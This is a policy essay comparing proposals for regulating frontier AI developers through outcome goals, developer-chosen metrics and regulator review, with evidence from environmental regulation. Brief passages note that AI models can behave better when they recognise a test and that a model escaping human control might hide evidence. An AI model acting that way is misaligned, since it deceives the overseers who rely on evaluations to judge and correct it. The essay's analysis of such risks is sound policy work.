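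Schuett and colleagues examined nine safety practices and concluded that most requirements should stay fairly abstract for now. For example, developers can filter dangerous material out of training data, but nobody knows all the ways data can make a model dangerous, so a specific filtering rule might do little good. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, also recommend a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development in the UK. Their agreement is not independent support, since both papers come largely from the Centre for the Governance of AI and Anderljung co-wrote both. Coglianese and Crum favor management-based regulation for a different reason, because AI systems and their uses vary so much.

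The obvious objection is that regulators can already write some detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that a regulator can specify what kinds of information developers must report. A rule that safety filters must run on all traffic, including contractors' chats, would be short and easy to check. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in August 2026, goes further and proposes binding federal minimum standards for every large developer's safety framework. The government would base the standards partly on companies' best existing practice and could not lower the level of safety from one round to the next. Such standards could achieve a lot, since a framework that combined the best practices of twelve companies would score three times the median in SaferAI's study.

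These rules are compatible with the proposal. A regulator can require a filter to cover all traffic and still let the company propose how to measure whether the filter works. The premise is most convincing for harder questions, such as how good a safeguard has to be and how to test for that. It may also stop being true, which is why Schuett and colleagues would add rules over time. A regulator could eventually require every developer to use a metric that had worked well for several of them.

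### Can anyone judge the measures without a goal?

A company can plan carefully without any standard for success. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, describe Responsible Care, a programme run by the chemical industry's trade association. Plant managers have to assess possible accidents, write an emergency plan, train staff and inform the surrounding community. The programme does not specify how safe a plant must be. Two plants could both comply even if one could be expected to have an explosion every ten years and the other every thousand years.

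The claim that nobody can judge such a plant is too strong. A neighbour could call it dangerous and the managers could disagree, but neither could appeal to a standard that the other had to accept. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, call a similar problem in AI a "democratic deficit". They argue that governments should decide how to weigh innovation against risk, because this is a choice about values and governments answer to the public. Under their scheme, governments set the outcomes that regulation must achieve, either as a number, such as the frequency of fraudulent transactions, or as a principle, such as a "reasonably low" accident rate for self-driving cars. A principle this vague would leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

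Ball is more sceptical of goals. He borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's distinction between systems built around processes and systems built around goals, and wants AI governance to be built around processes, like a constitution that sets out how to resolve disputes without naming the result. Courts already work this way. A jury can find a company careless even if no official has ever set a ceiling on risk.

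This shows that a society can judge safety measures case by case, but a jury usually does so after somebody has been hurt. Ball himself notes that very few injury cases reach trial, so courts produce little guidance for other companies. He also suggests that lawmakers could set targets for the private bodies in his scheme once there are better data, such as targets for the number of incidents that injure people or damage property. His disagreement with the proposal is therefore partly about when to set targets.

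A goal also makes it easier to judge the regulator. ARI's scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and GAO would review each part before then. But ARI does not propose a ceiling on risk, so GAO could confirm that examiners had enforced the standards and still have no agreed way to decide whether the remaining risk was too high.

There is some evidence that goals can help even without penalties. In the United States, reported releases of toxic chemicals fell significantly further in states that had adopted statewide reduction goals, although those states generally did not penalise companies for missing them. These states may also have differed from the others in other ways, so the goals may not have caused the whole difference.

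### Is any metric good enough?

The argument depends mostly on this premise. If no metric tracks the goal, a regulator could review metrics cheaply and expertly and still learn nothing about the risk.

A metric can be useful without being very accurate. Suppose that half of all safeguards are inadequate, and that a test fails 70 percent of the inadequate ones and 20 percent of the adequate ones. A regulator that treated every safeguard alike would be wrong half the time, while one that followed the test would be wrong a quarter of the time.

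The same test is less useful if inadequate safeguards are rare. If only 5 percent are inadequate, a pass lowers the chance that a safeguard is inadequate to about 2 percent, and only about one in six safeguards that fail the test is inadequate. A regulator could sensibly treat a failure as a reason to look more closely, but should not treat a pass as proof of safety.

Critics can reply that nobody knows what the 70 and 20 percent figures would be for AI. Researchers can measure how well a medical test works by following patients to see who becomes ill, but they have no record of AI catastrophes to compare with developers' test results. Evidence from other fields is also mixed, since airlines with fewer minor incidents did not have lower death rates. AI models can also behave better when they recognise a test.

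The premise is fairly plausible for common kinds of misuse but much weaker for the harms that could kill the most people. Criminals try to misuse models for cyberattacks often enough that a developer can compare its test results with the bypasses it finds in real use. Serious attempts to build biological weapons are much rarer, and a model that was escaping human control might hide the evidence.

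Where no good metric exists, a regulator could still conclude that the developer had not shown the risk to be acceptable, and require tighter access or more safeguards until the developer did so. ARI would similarly halt further development or deployment when there was a dispute about whether a safeguard was adequate, until the dispute was resolved. Developers would reasonably worry that a regulator could stop any model by starting a dispute, so they would need a quick way to appeal.

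### Can regulators afford to check?

Regulator review relies on Schuett and colleagues' assumption that assessing a safety practice is easier than specifying one. In the earlier example, the reviewer could spot near-copies of an old jailbreak without knowing how to design a better test.

Funding the reviews need not be an obstacle. If the regulator employed 40 reviewers at a total cost of $500,000 each per year, it would need $20 million a year, or about $1.7 million from each of 12 developers. ARI's scheme would cover only companies that had spent at least $100 million on training models in the past year, so even the smallest would pay less than 2 percent of what it spent on training. Companies' own staff would also have to spend time on the reviews.

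Ball doubts that a government would do the job well even if it could afford to. He points to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls on advanced AI chips. Although the controls have often had bipartisan support, Congress has underfunded the agency, which relies on outdated computer systems. Ball also thinks that a central AI regulator would attract lobbying from professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine. For instance, they might ask it to require that a licensed professional review AI systems' work, which would protect their income whether or not it made anyone safer.

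The concern about funding is well founded, as the railroad regulator's experience shows. Lobbying seems a smaller problem, because a regulator that could only accept or return metrics for a few catastrophic risks would have little to offer lawyers who wanted less competition. This could change if legislators later widened its powers.

Hadfield and Clark propose that companies buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators, because they doubt that governments will develop the technology to oversee AI. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of their paper, argues that private regulators would not compete by lowering standards, because each would lose its licence unless it could show that it achieved the government's outcomes.

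This could work well for bank fraud, which happens every day. But a private regulator responsible for preventing a once-in-a-century disaster could not show within any normal licence period that it was succeeding. The government would have to judge it by its methods and metrics, so officials would still need the skills the scheme was meant to supply. Clark also co-founded Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate.

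The scheme also has to be compulsory. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models a regulatory market mathematically, assumes that the government can make every AI company that wants to deploy advanced systems use at least one regulator. Ball's scheme and California's audits are voluntary.

ARI would start with government examiners because there is no healthy market of private verifiers yet. If one develops, each developer would choose a verifier to examine it alongside the government. Eventually two verifiers, one chosen by the developer and one by the government, might do most of this work. Developers would pay the verifiers through a fund that the regulator controls. The government would always do some examinations itself and would never delegate the decision on whether a framework is adequate.

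Two examiners will miss fewer inadequate safeguards than one. If each misses 30 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9 percent. The benefit shrinks if they use the same tests. ARI would also investigate any marked disagreement between them.

The table compares how these proposals divide the work.

| Proposal | Who decides what is required | Who chooses the metrics | Who checks |
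|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Government sets outcomes | Mostly private regulators | Private regulators check companies, and government checks the private regulators |
| Ball | Private bodies set standards, and lawmakers may add targets later | Private bodies | Private bodies check companies, and a government commission checks the private bodies |
| Schuett and colleagues | Government sets broad principles at first | Mostly developers | Regulator, with help from outside experts |
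| Coglianese and Crum | Government requires companies to manage their risks | Companies | Regulator |
| ARI | Government sets minimum standards for frameworks | Developers, within those standards | Government, perhaps with private verifiers later |
| The proposal discussed here | Regulator sets an outcome goal | Developers | Regulator, perhaps with help from private bodies |

### Measured effects of management-based rules

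The claim that the proposal would beat the alternatives depends partly on whether management-based rules work, since developers would still write and follow their own plans. Some of the best evidence on such rules comes from the 14 US states that adopted them for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Using data on just over 31,000 plants, Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, found that toxic releases fell further at plants subject to the rules than at plants that were not.

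Comparing states helps separate the effect of the rules from the effects of nationwide changes, such as better technology or a recession. But the states chose whether to adopt the rules, and those that did may already have been more serious about pollution. An AI regulator could not repeat a study like Bennear's, because there are only about a dozen frontier developers.

Plants also report their own releases, and they don't have to report a chemical if they use less than a certain amount of it. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds, a plant that cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,500 might reduce its releases only from 1,000 pounds to 900, but its recorded releases would fall to zero. According to an EPA research summary, this effect may account for up to 40 percent of the recorded fall in Massachusetts. At 40 percent, a recorded fall of 100 tons would include only 60 tons of real improvement.

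Better oversight can also change the reported figures. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that when regulators get better at monitoring pollution, reported releases can rise or fall, depending on how well the regulators can verify the reports. The same could happen to AI developers' incident reports.

Conventional regulation has mixed results too. In 1998 the EPA issued a rule to cut toxic releases from pulp and paper mills. Gray and Shadbegian studied about 150 mills from 1991 to 2009 and found that chloroform releases fell by almost exactly the 99 percent the EPA had predicted, but other toxic air pollutants fell by less than predicted. *Retrospective analyses are hard* found little or no additional reduction in toxic air emissions from oil refining, pharmaceuticals and wood furniture under EPA standards based on available technology.

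These studies give no reason to dismiss management-based rules as paperwork, but they do not show that such rules are better than conventional ones. They also concern routine pollution, which regulators can measure every year. None tests the parts the proposal would add, such as official review of each company's metrics.

### When the metric improves and incidents rise

One way to compare the proposal with its alternatives is to imagine a developer whose figures disagree. Its tests show that 3 percent of serious attempts at misuse get past the safeguards, down from 5 percent a year earlier. But the number of serious bypasses it finds in real use has risen from 4 a year to 10. If the true rate were still 4, chance alone would produce 10 or more in fewer than 1 percent of years. There are three likely explanations:

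- Attackers are trying more often. At the tested rates, attempts would have risen from 80 to about 333.
- The company's test no longer resembles real attacks.
- The company has improved its monitoring and now finds bypasses that it used to miss.

Under the proposal, the company would have stated beforehand how many bypasses would cast doubt on its argument. Once bypasses exceeded that number, the regulator could examine the company's records to find out which explanation was right. If attackers were trying more often, the company would need to cut the bypass rate to 1.2 percent to get back to four bypasses a year. If the test was out of date, the company would have to replace it. If monitoring had improved, the company might deserve praise. The regulator would need access to the records to determine which of these had happened, and some power to penalise or restrict the company to make it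 act.

**Prescriptive rules.** A regulator that had prescribed a particular filter and test would find the company in full compliance. The regulator would have to change the rule, which could take years. But if somebody discovered a reliable fix, a prescriptive rule would be a good way to make every developer adopt it.

**Licensing.** A regulator that licensed models could suspend the licence at once, the strongest response available. But the improved test result might have helped the company get the licence, and the regulator would still have to work out why incidents had risen. Licensing also needs clear criteria, which ARI says the federal government's interventions in model releases have lacked. A licence could be a useful addition to the proposal if the regulator withheld it until the company had an acceptable metric, though this would delay the release of some safe and useful models.

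**Disclosure alone.** If companies had to publish both figures, outside researchers might notice the conflict, at little cost to the government. But nobody would have to investigate it. If publication were voluntary, the company could publish the falling bypass rate and omit the incidents. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) cite a study in which Kim and Lyon found bias in companies' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas reductions and concluded that the reductions might be "no more than greenwash".

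**Liability.** Victims could sue over harm from the incidents however good the company's test results were, which would give the company a reason to care about more than its metric. But nobody could sue over a bypass that caused no harm, even if it was a warning of something worse. Ball argues that developers should not normally be liable when customers misuse their models, just as telephone companies are not liable for fraud committed by phone. Bankruptcy also limits what lawsuits can deter, since a company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it.

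**Insurance.** An insurer that had to pay for the harm would have a reason to track incidents and might raise the company's premium sooner than a regulator could act. But an insured company also has less to lose from an accident, which economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can do more good than harm under the right conditions, but notes that critics have found insurers underpricing risks to win customers and encouraging superficial compliance. He suggests making developers insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, owned by its customers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund his research. The insurer would need much the same tests and incident records as a regulator to set its premiums, so insurance would not remove the need for good metrics.

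The proposal is best at finding out what has gone wrong, but licensing and liability put more pressure on the company to fix it. The claim that the proposal beats the alternatives is therefore hard to defend if the proposal has to replace all of them. The claim is more convincing if the regulator can also restrict a model and victims can still sue.

### False assurance and blame

A stated goal could make people feel safer than they are. If a regulator announced a risk ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year, some people would assume the actual risk was that low, especially after the regulator had accepted a company's metrics.

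This could cause harm even if the metrics were informative. In the earlier example, passing a test lowered the chance that a safeguard was inadequate from 5 percent to about 2 percent. If the company then gave three times as many people access to the model, and harm rose in proportion, the expected harm would be higher than before the test.

The regulator could reduce false assurance by publishing the range of risk estimates that the evidence supports, along with a list of risks that no accepted metric covers. Some people would still remember only the ceiling. But false assurance can also arise without a goal, since companies already publish long safety frameworks without saying how much risk they accept.

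A ceiling can also discourage further improvement once a company is below it. An AI regulator could prevent this by requiring companies to keep reducing risk where reasonably practicable, as the UK's nuclear rules do.

A company could also use the regulator's acceptance to avoid blame after a disaster. Ball's scheme deliberately protects companies certified by a private body from misuse lawsuits, unless the companies were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the government revoked the body's licence for negligence, every company the body had certified would lose this protection. Ball intends this to deter companies from choosing a lenient body. But the government might hesitate to revoke a licence if that would expose several careful companies to lawsuits along with one careless one.

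Under ARI's approach, by contrast, no examination result would give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption in its favour. This suits the proposal better, because a regulator that accepts a metric has judged only that the metric is a reasonable way to track a risk, not that the model is safe or that the company will run it carefully.

ARI's approach could make companies less candid. If a developer gives the regulator a list of its metric's weaknesses, plaintiffs might later use the list against it in court, so its lawyers would probably advise it to keep the list short. Legislators could bar plaintiffs from using the list as evidence but still let them prove the same weaknesses from the company's test results and internal records.
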